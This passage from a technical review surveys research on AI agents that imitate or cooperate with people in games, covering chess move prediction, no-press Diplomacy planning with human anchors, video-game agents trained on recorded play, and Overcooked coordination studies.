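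Zhang and colleagues describe the result against players rated 2500 as grandmaster strength. Those players are better than 99.6% of Lichess users, but people earn the grandmaster title through an international rating, not a Lichess blitz rating. The trial also provides little evidence about whether Allie seems human, since everyone knew they were playing a program. In a survey after the games, 28.9% of respondents strongly agreed that Allie played like a person, compared with 24.8% for Maia. Several complained that Allie blundered late in games or thought for too long when only one move was reasonable.

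### Predicting the very best players

Maia-3's training data included few games by players rated far above 2600, so its predictions of their moves are unreliable. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) improves these predictions by adding an engine's analysis, without any fixed penalty. Stockfish evaluates the 16 moves that Maia-3 rates most likely, and a small network then adjusts Maia-3's probabilities. The network learns from human games how much weight to give the evaluations, and this weight can vary with the kind of position.

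In blitz games by players rated above 3000, Matilda raised move-matching accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. To isolate the effect of the engine, Carlson trained two smaller versions on identical data, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without. The evaluations reduced the loss, the average of −log p, by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6% for those above 3000. Evaluations from Leela, which searches differently, had about the same effect up to 3000 and a somewhat smaller effect above that.

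Matilda improved on Maia-3 by less than 1% between ratings of 2500 and 2800, and the gain rose sharply at 2800. This rise is partly a product of the experiment's design, so it doesn't show that calculation starts to matter only at 2800. Carlson supplied engine evaluations for blitz games only from 2800 upwards, and nearly all the positions below that came from blitz. In rapid games, where the evaluations started at 2500, the gain for players rated 2700 to 2800 was 6.8%, though part of this may come from adapting Maia-3, which learned from blitz, to slower games.

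Cheating is a more serious concern. Engine accounts and accounts Lichess had flagged for cheating supplied between 76% and 98% of the raw data for ratings above 3000. Carlson removed them, which left 105 players in that part of the test. If some cheaters remained, Stockfish's top-ranked move would look like a good prediction of human play, and Matilda's gains do come from such moves. Among players rated above 2800, its predictions were 34.5% better than Maia-3's when the player chose Stockfish's top-ranked move and 3.8% worse when the player chose another move.

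Go provides evidence that cheating isn't the whole explanation. Carlson combined a search by KataGo, a strong open-source program, with KataGo's network for imitating people. Adding the search improved predictions of professionals' moves by 1.8% for 2014 and 2015 and by 2.2% for 2025. The professionals in the earlier period played before programs surpassed them, so they can't have been copying superhuman moves. For strong amateurs, the search made practically no difference.

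Even for the best players, adding an engine also makes Matilda's predictions worse when they depart from the engine's choice. Carlson measured prediction rather than results in games, so Matilda's playing strength is unknown.

### Diplomacy without messages

In chess, an agent can become superhuman without seeing a human game. Diplomacy is different because a player needs the cooperation of others. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 wins. Each turn, they secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, then reveal them together. A unit can support another player's unit, and few players get far without such help. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they can signal their intentions only through their orders.

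If nobody wins, each player's score is their squared centre count divided by the sum of all players' squared centre counts. Seven equally good players would therefore average one seventh, or 14.3%.

In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained DipNet to imitate human play from more than 150,000 games, then trained a version of it further by self-play. Both versions beat popular rule-based programs. But Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, note that self-play made the agent better among other self-play agents and worse among imitators of people. They describe a similar problem with DORA, which learned entirely by self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but did badly in the seven-player game unless the other players were copies of itself.

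In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can find a strategy that is safe against any opponent. With seven players, self-play can instead produce conventions that people don't share about whom to support and when to attack.

#### Planning with a human anchor

Ordinary tree search doesn't work in Diplomacy, because the players act at the same time and the value of an order depends on what the others are ordering. Jacob and colleagues started instead from an algorithm called hedge, which simulates the same turn over and over. In each round, every simulated player favours the actions that would have done best on average in the earlier rounds. Their version, piKL-hedge, adds a human anchor. A player chooses action a with probability proportional to

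exp((Q(a) + λ log τ(a)) / (κ + λ)),

where Q(a) is the average value that a would have had against the others' choices so far, and κ is a temperature that shrinks towards zero. Once κ has vanished, the expression becomes τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), the same solution as for a single chess move. The difference is that Q now depends on the other players, who follow the same rule. The simulated players therefore plan against opponents who are sensible and fairly human, too.

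To keep the calculation manageable, the program considers only about 30 actions drawn from the imitator for each player. A network trained on human games estimates the value of the resulting positions.

With λ = 0.1, the program predicted human orders as accurately as the imitator and scored 1.4 times as much as the imitator when playing against six copies of it. With λ = 0.001, the program was much stronger but less accurate, though it still beat search without an anchor by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. Unlike in chess, search didn't improve on the imitator's predictions at any setting, but anchoring the search weakly to human play seemed to make it stronger.

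That last advantage is small and could plausibly be due to chance. In games among a mixed pool of eight programs, the anchored search averaged 32.9% and a search without an anchor averaged 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points.

#### Diplodocus

To do well among people, an agent should predict them accurately and then respond well, which may mean playing differently from them. Bakhtin and colleagues built this distinction into Diplodocus. During planning, Diplodocus gives each simulated player a random λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, so some stick closely to human habits while others play nearly the best action available. Diplodocus itself plays with λ = 0.0001, except on the first turn, when a higher value makes its openings more varied and more human.

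Bakhtin and colleagues also used this planning method during self-play, so the agent learned what positions are worth when strong, human-like players continue from them. They trained two versions, "High" and "Low", with the simulated players in "High" kept closer to the human anchor.

In a population of earlier programs, the two versions averaged 28% and 29%. An agent that began from a human imitator but then trained by self-play without a penalty averaged 15%, and its play drifted away from people's, so starting from human data was not enough. BRBot, which trained to play as well as possible against pure imitators, averaged 18%. Bakhtin and colleagues give as one reason that people make fewer terrible moves than their imitators do, so an agent that expects those moves prepares for the wrong opponents.

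They then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program. The people knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. They received an hourly wage, so they had no financial reason to collude.

| Player | Rank among 43 with at least five games | Average score | Standard error | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 4 | 50 |
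| Best-ranked person | 2 | 25% | 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 3 | 50 |

The ranks come from Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of the opposition and the country each player received. Bakhtin and colleagues note that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much more convincing. Diplodocus, which had a human anchor, performed at expert level, while DORA, which learned only from self-play, did no better than an average participant.

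Three experts also reviewed games by the four programs without knowing which was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with. They disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while another called it very weak. Each expert saw different games, so some of the disagreement may come from the games they saw. One described the High version as "A boring human, but a human nonetheless." However, the experts were comparing the programs with one another and not with people, so their verdicts don't show that Diplodocus could pass for a person.

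Meta later combined planning of this kind with a language model in Cicero, which plays the version of Diplomacy with messages.

### Stronger than any human player

When an agent imitates the strongest players, most corrections from search have so far brought its play closer to theirs. This can't continue indefinitely, because an agent with the same policy as the best player is only as strong as that player. A stronger agent must sometimes choose differently, and move-matching accuracy can't be used to judge those choices because there are no records of people playing at that strength.

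How much an agent would have to differ from human play to become much stronger is an open question. Allie's results suggest that a few different moves may be enough. But some of the moves that make programs superhuman may be ones that people hardly consider, and anchoring an agent to human play makes those moves less likely. If the imitator gives a move a probability of one in a million, the move must be better by about 13.8λ to become as likely as one that nearly everyone plays. At λ = 0.1 that is 1.38, more than the difference between a draw and a win. Matilda can raise the probability of a move outside Maia-3's first 16 only by lowering the probabilities of other moves.

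Designers can reduce λ, but then the anchor has little influence wherever the estimated values differ noticeably. At the λ with which Diplodocus plays, an advantage of 0.001 in expected score multiplies an action's odds by about 22,000, so the anchor mainly affects the choice between actions that are almost equally good. That may be enough to preserve human conventions in Diplomacy, where several alliances can be about equally promising. The anchor would have much less effect in a chess position where the best move is one that no person would find.

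## Video-game agents trained on recorded play

Unlike a chess record, which gives both the position and the move, a recording of a video game is often only a video. An agent that learns from it has to work out what is happening from the screen, then respond with key presses and mouse movements, typically 20 times a second.

The tasks are also much longer. In Minecraft, players gather materials and turn them into tools and buildings. Making a diamond pickaxe usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions at that rate. Collecting one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, even if the player is already facing the tree. An agent that chose at random whether to attack would succeed once in 2^60 (about a billion billion) attempts. Self-play works in chess because random play sometimes wins, but random play in Minecraft almost never earns a reward to learn from.

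In an early example, *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, Pearce and Zhu (2021) trained an agent to imitate human play in a shooting game. They used 95 hours of play collected from public servers, along with some expert demonstrations. The agent played about as well as the game's medium-difficulty bots, in a style that Pearce and Zhu described as humanlike.

### Recovering the missing actions

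Far more gameplay video is available without recorded player actions than with them. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues found a way to use the video without them to train Minecraft agents.

The researchers first paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while a program recorded their keys and mouse. They then used these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers what the player did at a given moment from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next. If the view swings left between two frames, the player moved the mouse left, whatever the reason. The model got 90.6% of key presses right and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement. It needed about a hundredth as much data as behavioural cloning, and later tests suggested that 100 hours of contractors' play would have been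 nearly enough.

The researchers then collected 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web and filtered it down to 70,000 usable hours. The inverse dynamics model labelled every frame with an action, and a second network, the agent, learned to predict those actions from past frames alone. The agent learned to chop down trees, swim, hunt and make simple items, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Some of this gap may reflect different aims, since nobody had told the agent what to make and people in online videos do many different things.

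Baker and colleagues next fine-tuned the agent by training it further on a narrower task, imitating recordings of contractors building a house in ten minutes. The agent then made 213 times as many crafting tables as before and began to make stone tools. If both figures count tables in the same way, it was making about 40 an hour, seven times the contractors' rate. That is a large gain in competence, but making so many tables would be odd behaviour for a person.

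Finally, they used reinforcement learning, rewarding the agent for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. They started from a version trained to imitate videos of the early game, and preserved its skills by adding a KL-divergence penalty for departing from what it had learned by imitation. The agent has to chop wood long before it can smelt iron, and without the penalty it seemed to lose the later skills before it could use them.

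| Item obtained within ten minutes | Agent | People with the same goal |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

Baker and colleagues use "human-level" to describe the agent's success rate for the first two items. They did not measure whether it moved or made decisions like a person, so any human-likeness that remained after the reward training is incidental.

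### More games and other sources of labels

Later projects trained one agent on many games. In *Pixels to Play*, Yue, Green and colleagues (2025) combined labelled play by paid annotators with public videos labelled by an inverse dynamics model. The videos helped a lot when labels were scarce. With a tenth of the labelled data, adding the videos lowered perplexity on new recordings from 1.40 to 1.08. The researchers informally judged that the agent played simple games at the level of a novice. They also describe its behaviour as recognisably human-like, but did not test this.

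Two larger projects followed in January 2026. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) released Open P2P, a successor to that agent. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) used another source of labels, videos in which players show their controller on screen with the pressed buttons lit up.

| Agent | Recorded play | Games | Source of the actions | Evidence of human-likeness |
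|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 70,000 hours | Minecraft | Inferred from changes in the picture | None |
| Open P2P | 8,300 hours | Over 40 | Recorded from keyboard and mouse | Counts of unnatural moves, without people for comparison |
| NitroGen | 40,000 hours | Over 1,000 | Read from the controller on the screen | None |

The Open P2P paper reports tests that compare four sizes of its model with one another, though it describes the best one as competitive with human players. In a simple racing game, the largest model took 36.8 seconds per lap and the smallest 41.1. Evaluators who did not know which model they were watching also counted faults in videos of the shooters *Doom* and *Quake*, including behaviour unlike a person's, such as running in loops or moving backwards. They counted 9 cases of such behaviour in about 15 minutes of play by the largest model and 16 in about 16 minutes by the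 smallest. They didn't score any human players, who also back away from enemies in shooters, so the count for a person is unknown.

NitroGen's label reader, which identified button presses from the controller shown on screen, was right in 96% of frames. Magne and colleagues hid that controller from the agent so that it couldn't copy the button presses. They also discarded stretches of video in which the player was inactive more than half the time, because an agent trained on all the video did nothing too often. This probably made NitroGen a better player, but it also removed pauses that a faithful imitation of people would include.

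The researchers tested NitroGen on 30 tasks in 10 games, such as defeating a boss or reaching a location, and report that it had some success in many of them without further training. They also held one action game out of the training data, then trained NitroGen on 30 hours of it. Its success rate was 52% higher in combat and 25% higher in navigation than that of an identical network trained only on those 30 hours, but only 5% higher in tasks peculiar to that game. NitroGen seems to have learned skills that many games share. The researchers were aiming for general competence and used human play because it was the data available.

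Other recent agents also use language. *APPRENTICE* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that SIMA 2 learns keyboard and mouse control across many virtual worlds, while Lumine and Game-TARS learn to reason in words as well as act.

### When the average of two good actions is a bad one

Suppose a character is running towards a tree. Half the players in the recordings turn 30 degrees left and the other half 30 degrees right. A network that outputs a single angle x, and learns by reducing the squared error, will minimise

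½(x + 30)² + ½(x − 30)².

This is smallest at x = 0, so the agent runs straight into the tree, which none of the players did. A chess imitator avoids this problem because it averages probabilities, not moves.

Video-game agents can pick left or right, and never the average of the two, if their designers divide mouse movements into ranges and have the network give each range a probability. This loses precision because the network can't distinguish between movements within a range. Open P2P uses narrower ranges for smaller movements. Once it has picked a range, it draws an exact value from a bell curve fitted to recorded movements and cut off at the edges of the range. Yue and colleagues found that this made control smoother.

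An agent also has to choose actions that go together. Suppose half the players press the left key and turn the camera left, while the other half press the right key and turn the camera right. An agent that chose the key and the camera movement independently would press one way and turn the other in half of all frames. Open P2P can press up to four keys while moving the mouse and clicking, so giving every combination its own probability would require far too many outputs. The network instead makes eight choices in sequence, each depending on the ones before.

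An agent's choices must also be consistent over time. If it chose left or right independently in every frame, with equal odds, it would keep the same direction for ten frames, or half a second, only once in 512 tries. The view would soon change and favour one side, but the agent would shake until then. One solution is to include the network's recent actions in its input, so that it can continue a turn it has begun.

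Players hold keys down for many frames, so an agent that sees its past actions can predict the next one very accurately by repeating the last, but it plays terribly if it does this. The standard illustration is a driving program that learns to brake whenever its brake light is on. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that their agent predicted recorded actions well but played badly until they hid its past actions. The Open P2P team could show past actions again by using more data and a separate network for choosing actions. They judged the result more human-like because the agent held an action for several frames before switching, but they supported this with example videos and no measurements.

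The researchers measured how much the agent relied on the picture by replacing about half the frames with frames from other scenes in the same game, leaving the record of actions unchanged, and checking how much the predictions changed. The predictions of larger models trained on more data generally changed more, which suggests that these models depended less on copying their last action.

NitroGen uses a generative policy, which produces actions from random noise and needs no ranges. During training, the program mixes a recorded action a with random noise ε:

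a_t = (1 − t)ε + ta.

The network takes the mixture and the picture as input and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the action. During play, the agent starts from pure noise (t = 0) and takes 16 small steps in the predicted direction to reach t = 1.

This training also uses squared error, so the network still averages, but it averages over directions from the current mixture. If −1 stands for the left turn and 1 for the right, a mixture of 0.2 halfway through (t = 0.5) is about 2.2 times as likely to have come from a right turn as from a left one, so the average direction leads further right. The next mixture is then even more likely to have come from a right turn. Each starting point ends up at one of the two turns, and the noise determines which one. NitroGen produces 16 consecutive actions at once in this way, and Magne and colleagues found that its movement was more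 consistent than when it produced one at a time.

### Why reward training produces unnatural movement

Recordings of play show how people moved, but a reward usually depends only on what the agent achieved and how quickly. An agent that alternates between tiny left and right turns ends up in about the same place as one that runs straight ahead. If both earn the same reward, training does not favor the steadier one. The same is true of spinning on the spot between fights. People avoid such movements because they are tiring and make the screen hard to follow, but neither problem affects a program.

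Rewards can also favour inhuman speed and precision. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. With a common discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward that arrives 50 steps later counts for about 40% less. If quicker reactions or better aim earn more reward, training keeps improving them beyond human ability.

Designers can penalize each fault, as Milani and colleagues did for wild camera movements, or manually add a delay to the agent's actions, but they have to anticipate every fault. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the agent to pieces of human movement.

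### Building behaviour from human movements

Their method, Macro Action Quantization (MAQ), first learns a small "codebook" of movements from human demonstrations. The program cuts the demonstrations into overlapping segments of, for example, nine consecutive actions. An encoder network turns each segment, together with the situation in which it began, into a list of numbers e. The program replaces e with the nearest entry in the codebook, e_k, and a decoder network tries to reconstruct the segment from that entry and the situation. Training minimises

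‖m − m̃‖² + ‖sg[e] − e_k‖² + β‖e − sg[e_k]‖²,

where m is the human segment, m̃ is the reconstruction, and sg means that training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. The first term makes the reconstruction accurate. The second moves the codebook entry towards the encoder's output, and the third, with a weight β of 0.25, keeps the output close to the entry.

The agent then learns through reinforcement learning which entries to choose. Most of the experiments used 16 entries, each standing for a kind of movement that the decoder adapts to the situation. The agent picks one, carries out all nine actions, and picks again. It still learns from the reward which movements to use, but it can no longer produce a shaking motion that resembles nothing in the demonstrations.

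Guo and colleagues tested MAQ on a simulated robot hand rather than on video games. The hand had four tasks: opening a door, hammering a nail, twirling a pen and moving a ball. Each task had 25 human demonstrations, 22 for training and 3 for testing. The researchers added the codebook to three reinforcement learning methods: SAC, which normally learns from reward alone, and IQL and RLPD, which also use demonstrations.

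To compare an agent's movements with the test demonstrations, they used dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two sequences to align them as closely as possible and then measures the remaining distance. They rescaled the results so that a random agent scores 0 and the test demonstrations, compared with each other, score 1. A negative score means the agent moved less like people than a random agent did.

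Nineteen evaluators also watched pairs of videos. In the first test, each pair showed a person and an agent, and the evaluators picked the one they thought was the person. In the second, both videos could show agents, and the evaluators picked the more human-like one.

| Agent | Task success | Similarity to people | Picked over a real person | Share of all comparisons won in the second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
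| Behavioural cloning | 11% | 0.16 | 24% | 43% |
| IQL | 14% | 0.21 | 13% | 38% |
| IQL with MAQ | 39% | 0.63 | 32% | 61% |
| SAC | 19% | −0.49 | 19% | 14% |
| SAC with MAQ | 28% | 0.56 | 34% | 61% |
| RLPD | 68% | 0.10 | 24% | 38% |
| RLPD with MAQ | 52% | 0.56 | 39% | 71% |

Human-likeness improved with all three methods on both of the study's independent measures. The similarity scores are better than they look, because on the paper's raw figures the demonstrations used for training would themselves score only about 0.62. The MAQ agents were therefore about as close to the test demonstrations as other human demonstrations were. This doesn't show that they are indistinguishable from people, because similarity scores, like move-matching accuracy, can favour an agent that always does the typical thing, and each task had only three test demonstrations.

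The evaluators could still often tell the best agent from a real person. They mistook it for the person 39% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They compared each agent with a real person only 76 times, so the 39% could easily be off by ten percentage points. In the second test, people won 74% of their comparisons and the best agent won 71%, but those figures include comparisons with much less convincing agents.

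Competence affected the verdicts, as in other tests with human judges. One evaluator rejected an agent because it could not lift the hammer. But competence can't explain the main result, because the plain RLPD agent succeeded most often and still looked less human than the MAQ agents. It opened the door by pressing the handle with the back of its hand, and one evaluator described the hand as "glitching" through the handle.

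The codebook improved success for IQL and SAC but reduced it for RLPD, mostly because of the hammer task, where success fell from 100% to 56%. People had taken an average of 451 steps to drive in the nail, while the agents were allowed only 200. When Guo and colleagues raised the limit to 450 steps, success with MAQ rose to 72%. Much of the apparent loss of competence therefore came from moving at a human pace under a time limit too short for the average demonstrator.

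### Recovering from unfamiliar situations

An agent trained only on recordings of good play rarely sees how to recover from a mistake. DAgger addresses this problem by having an expert correct the agent as it plays. Zhou and colleagues describe a failure to recover in NS-Shaft, a game in which the player drops from ledge to ledge and must avoid spikes. A conveyor belt carried their cloned agent over an edge. The agent released the right arrow key, did nothing as it fell, and landed on the spikes.

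In the Apprentice method, an agent that sees only the screen learns from programs that read the positions of objects directly from the game. The researchers wrote one program for each of nine browser games to choose good actions. The agent first learned to imitate 25 successful runs by these programs on each of 45 tasks. It then played for itself, and at every step it learned to predict the action the program would have taken. It also received a reward when an action it had tried matched the program's.

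Corrections counted for more in critical situations. To identify these, the researchers simulated n wrong actions in a row and checked whether the program could still rescue the game. If σ is the largest number of mistakes it could survive, the weight is

κ = 1 + β/(1 + σ),

so a step counts for more when there is less room for error.

Correction raised the share of successful attempts across all tasks from 43.3% to 57.8%. In NS-Shaft it rose from 60% to 90%, and the agent learned to steer in mid-air onto a ledge. But success in the obstacle game Cubefield fell from 95% to 82.5%.

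Incomplete versions of the method did worse than no correction at all. The success rate was 28.1% when the agent learned only by imitating the program's corrections, 39.4% when it learned only from the reward, and 40.6% without the extra weight on critical steps. The experiment shows that correction during play can help a great deal, but can also harm an agent if the training is badly balanced.

Apprentice also handles inactivity better than NitroGen, whose developers filtered it out. In 93% of the recorded steps, the right action was to change nothing. Zhou and colleagues kept all these steps but gave less weight to those far from a key press, since the agent learns when to jump from the moments just before a jump. This gave a success rate 31 percentage points higher than dropping waiting steps at random.

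None of this makes Apprentice human-like. Its teachers are programs with access to information that no player has, and the researchers did not compare its play with people's. Open P2P's developers used corrections from people instead. An annotator watched the agent play, took over when it got stuck or behaved oddly, and handed back control once it had recovered. In these sessions, the agent learned only from the annotator's actions, which made up less than 1% of its training data. Yue and colleagues don't report how the agent performs without these corrections. Such corrections may remove some human failures along with the artificial ones. Beginners get stuck too, and an annotator who steps in every time teaches the agent to play like someone more experienced.

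## Playing alongside people

A program that beats people at a game can still be a poor partner for them. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why with two small examples in which a program expects perfect play from a person. In the competitive game, the program takes a branch that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 if its human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, where both players receive the same reward, the program takes a branch worth 8 if its partner chooses well, but both get 1 if the partner makes a mistake. Expecting perfect play therefore does a program little harm against an opponent but can greatly reduce its reward with a partner.

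### Two chefs in a corridor

Much of the research on partners uses a simplified version of the cooking video game Overcooked. Two chefs move around a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns a shared reward of 20 points. One of the standard kitchens, Coordination Ring, is a narrow corridor around a central counter. The chefs never meet head-on if they both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise.

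Self-play rewards walking clockwise and walking anticlockwise equally, so an agent settles on one by chance. If it always walks clockwise and is then paired with a person who walks anticlockwise, they meet in a corridor and neither can pass. The agent has never practised getting out of a blocked corridor, because its copies never came towards it. Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents keep colliding with people until the people gave way.

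In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which of these two problems matters more. They trained ten agents separately by self-play in each kitchen, then compared each agent's score when paired with a copy of itself to its scores when paired with the other nine. They then repeated the training, but at intervals they paired the ten agents with one another, saved every tenth situation from those games, and started later training games from the saved situations. The agents still trained only with copies of themselves, so they couldn't develop shared habits with one another, but they practised in situations that other agents produce.

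| Kitchen | Main difficulty | Score with a copy | Score with another agent | Score with another agent after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Avoiding collisions | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work between two rooms | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | Agreeing on a direction | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | Passing ingredients to the only chef who can cook | 199 | 138 | 193 |
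| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across a counter | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Most of the loss disappeared, so Gessler and colleagues attribute it largely to unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible habits. The result probably overstates how easy the problem is, because the saved situations came from the same agents that later served as test partners, and a person would create different ones. A sizeable gap also remained in Coordination Ring, where the changed agents scored 269 with copies of themselves and 198 with each other. This is expected because players in that kitchen have to agree on a direction.

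### Training with a model of people

Carroll and colleagues tried to prepare an agent to play with people by training it alongside a model that imitated them. They recruited pairs of players online and kept about 16 games in each of the five kitchens, discarding those that ended early or in which the pair scored less than one person could have alone. They used half of the games to train the human model by behavioural cloning and the other half to train a second model, the "proxy human", for testing.

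Both models received 64 hand-chosen facts about the kitchen, such as the positions of the nearest onion and the other player. The models sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other, so the researchers made them act at random after three steps in the same place. When paired with copies of themselves, most of the models played about as well as an average person in the first three kitchens in the table, but much worse in the last two.

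The researchers then trained a partner by reinforcement learning, with the human model as the other chef. In most kitchens they began with self-play and phased in the human model, because an agent that trained with a competent model from the start tended to let it do all the work.

Agents trained by self-play, alone or in a population of three, scored far less with the proxy human than when paired with themselves. They struggled even to match the imitator, the human model used directly as a partner. The agent trained with the human model generally scored highest. It had learned which actions lead to the most soup when the other chef behaves like a person, whereas the imitator only copied people.

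The effect was weaker with real people. Sixty participants each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent, trained by self-play, by population training or with the human model. The agent trained with the human model did best in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, where it also outscored pairs of people. From the other starting position, it left most of the hard work to the participant. It did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the human model was poor.

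Across all kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant against both self-play (p = 0.01) and population training (p < 0.01). However, the researchers had removed 41 games that were broken or in which the person hadn't cooperated. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Many of the uncooperative participants seemed to be testing the agents' limits, for example by getting in their way. Excluding them is fair when measuring teamwork, but people who use such agents will also test their limits.

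Carroll and colleagues suggest that the effect shrank because real people adapt and the proxy human does not. In Cramped Room, self-play agents kept to one route for delivering soup even when someone was standing in the way, and people learned to keep that route clear. The researchers didn't pair the imitator with people, but they infer that it would have done worse than the trained partner because imitators rarely outperform the people they copy. Maia 1100 is an exception, so the simulation is better evidence for the ranking than this inference.

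The best partner, the agent trained with the human model, stood out by adjusting to the other player. In Asymmetric Advantages, it used both pots, while self-play agents used only one and waited beside it as the person filled the other. In Coordination Ring, it kept to the shorter path when carrying a plate to collect soup, but usually followed the person's choice of direction when carrying onions.

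Carroll and colleagues also raised an objection to their own explanation. The human model behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with it exposes an agent to more situations, which might help whether or not the model resembled people. They thought this unlikely, but much of the later work supports a version of it.

### Varied partners instead of human records

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) replaced the human model with a group of artificial partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 self-play agents from different random starting points, so that they develop different habits. It saves three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. A new agent then learns to play with all 96. These partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

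Including low-skill partners in training mattered most. When the test partner was a model of human play, the agent's team delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 if the agent had trained only with fully trained partners. With an untrained test partner, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0.

In one study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of partners. The Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than agents trained by self-play, by population training or with a human model (p < 0.001 for each). People also preferred it to the agent trained with a human model, but the evidence for that was much weaker (p = 0.047). One participant wrote that some partners moved around them, while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

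The researchers trained the human model in this comparison on only half the data from five recorded games per kitchen. The study therefore shows that a varied group can be better than one model trained on so little data, but it doesn't show how well a better human model would do.

The Fictitious Co-Play agent showed some resemblance to people, although it was trained without any human data. In kitchens with two pots, both it and people used the pots about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one. An agent that has to work with many different partners may share some human habits because those habits are flexible.

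### What the training partners leave out

A crowd of artificial partners leaves out some of the ways people play, because every member was trained to score points. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, built a kitchen where onion soup and tomato soup earn the same reward but tomatoes are further away. All the self-play agents learned to make onion soup, though a person might well prefer to use tomatoes. An agent trained with them added onions to pots that already held a partner's tomatoes, and mixed soup earned nothing.

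Yu and colleagues gave some training partners hidden rewards, such as a bonus or penalty for picking up onions or placing tomatoes. With a scripted partner that only added tomatoes to pots, the resulting agent scored 278 points, compared with 16 for Fictitious Co-Play. In a study with 60 people, 12 in each of five kitchens, it was the only agent that added tomatoes correctly to a partly filled pot of tomatoes. In a kitchen with three kinds of order, it averaged 383 points, while the other three agents averaged 317 to 324. It had no clear advantage in the Coordination Ring kitchen, where people have fewer ways to express a preference.

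Models trained on recordings of human play also miss some of what people do. Yu and colleagues compared the human models released by Carroll's team with the original recordings on two measures, the share of onions a player put in pots and the share of soups the player delivered. People divided the work in many ways, and the models reproduced only some of them. This would be expected if one network learned from everyone's games and could not represent an individual's consistent preference for one job.

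Training an agent with a poor human model can be worse than using none. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) found that agents trained with simple cloned models did worse than self-play agents when paired with simulated people in many different kitchens. The researchers improved the human model by starting from a competent self-play agent and then training it on human games. The model could already cook, so it only had to learn how people depart from good play. Agents trained with the improved model did best, although the researchers tested them only in simulation.

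Records of human play can also help produce varied training partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a network that learns from recorded cooperation to generate partners with many styles of play. The records can come from artificial agents, people or both. Agents trained with these generated partners did better with real people than agents trained with earlier sets of artificial partners, and the best version used human data. Human data therefore seem useful, at least when the model preserves differences between people.

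Average scores can hide serious weaknesses in any of these agents. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) tests agents in unusual situations where the right response is obvious. For example, if a partner stops moving, the agent should take over their task. No agent trained by reinforcement learning passed more than 65% of the tests. A hand-written planner passed 86% of the tests with unusual kitchen states and 95% of those with unusual partners. Starting training from more varied situations improved the learned agents' test results but lowered their average score, so a developer who looked only at average scores would have rejected the change.

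### Learning about a partner during the game

An agent can also prepare for unfamiliar partners by training in many different kitchens. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that this might force an agent to learn more general habits, and Kunal Jha and others found in 2025 that agents trained this way cooperate well with people, even when they learn through self-play. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined varied kitchens with varied partners. Its agent also learned to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, and to do that well it has to anticipate its partner's next move.

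In the study, 73 people played with six kinds of agent in two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The new agent scored highest, although it had never trained in either kitchen, unlike four of the other five. People also rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. The agent predicted people's movements better than chance, and a simple classifier could estimate a partner's skill from the agent's internal state. These estimates loosely matched how much experience people said they had.

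The agent also used this information when deciding, at one point in Coordination Ring, whether to put an onion in the nearer pot or use it to fill the other. With a skilled artificial partner, it used the nearer pot, because the partner would probably add the next onion. With a poor partner, it tended to fill the other pot so that at least one soup would start cooking. It had learned to model partners without learning to imitate people, since its training used no human records.

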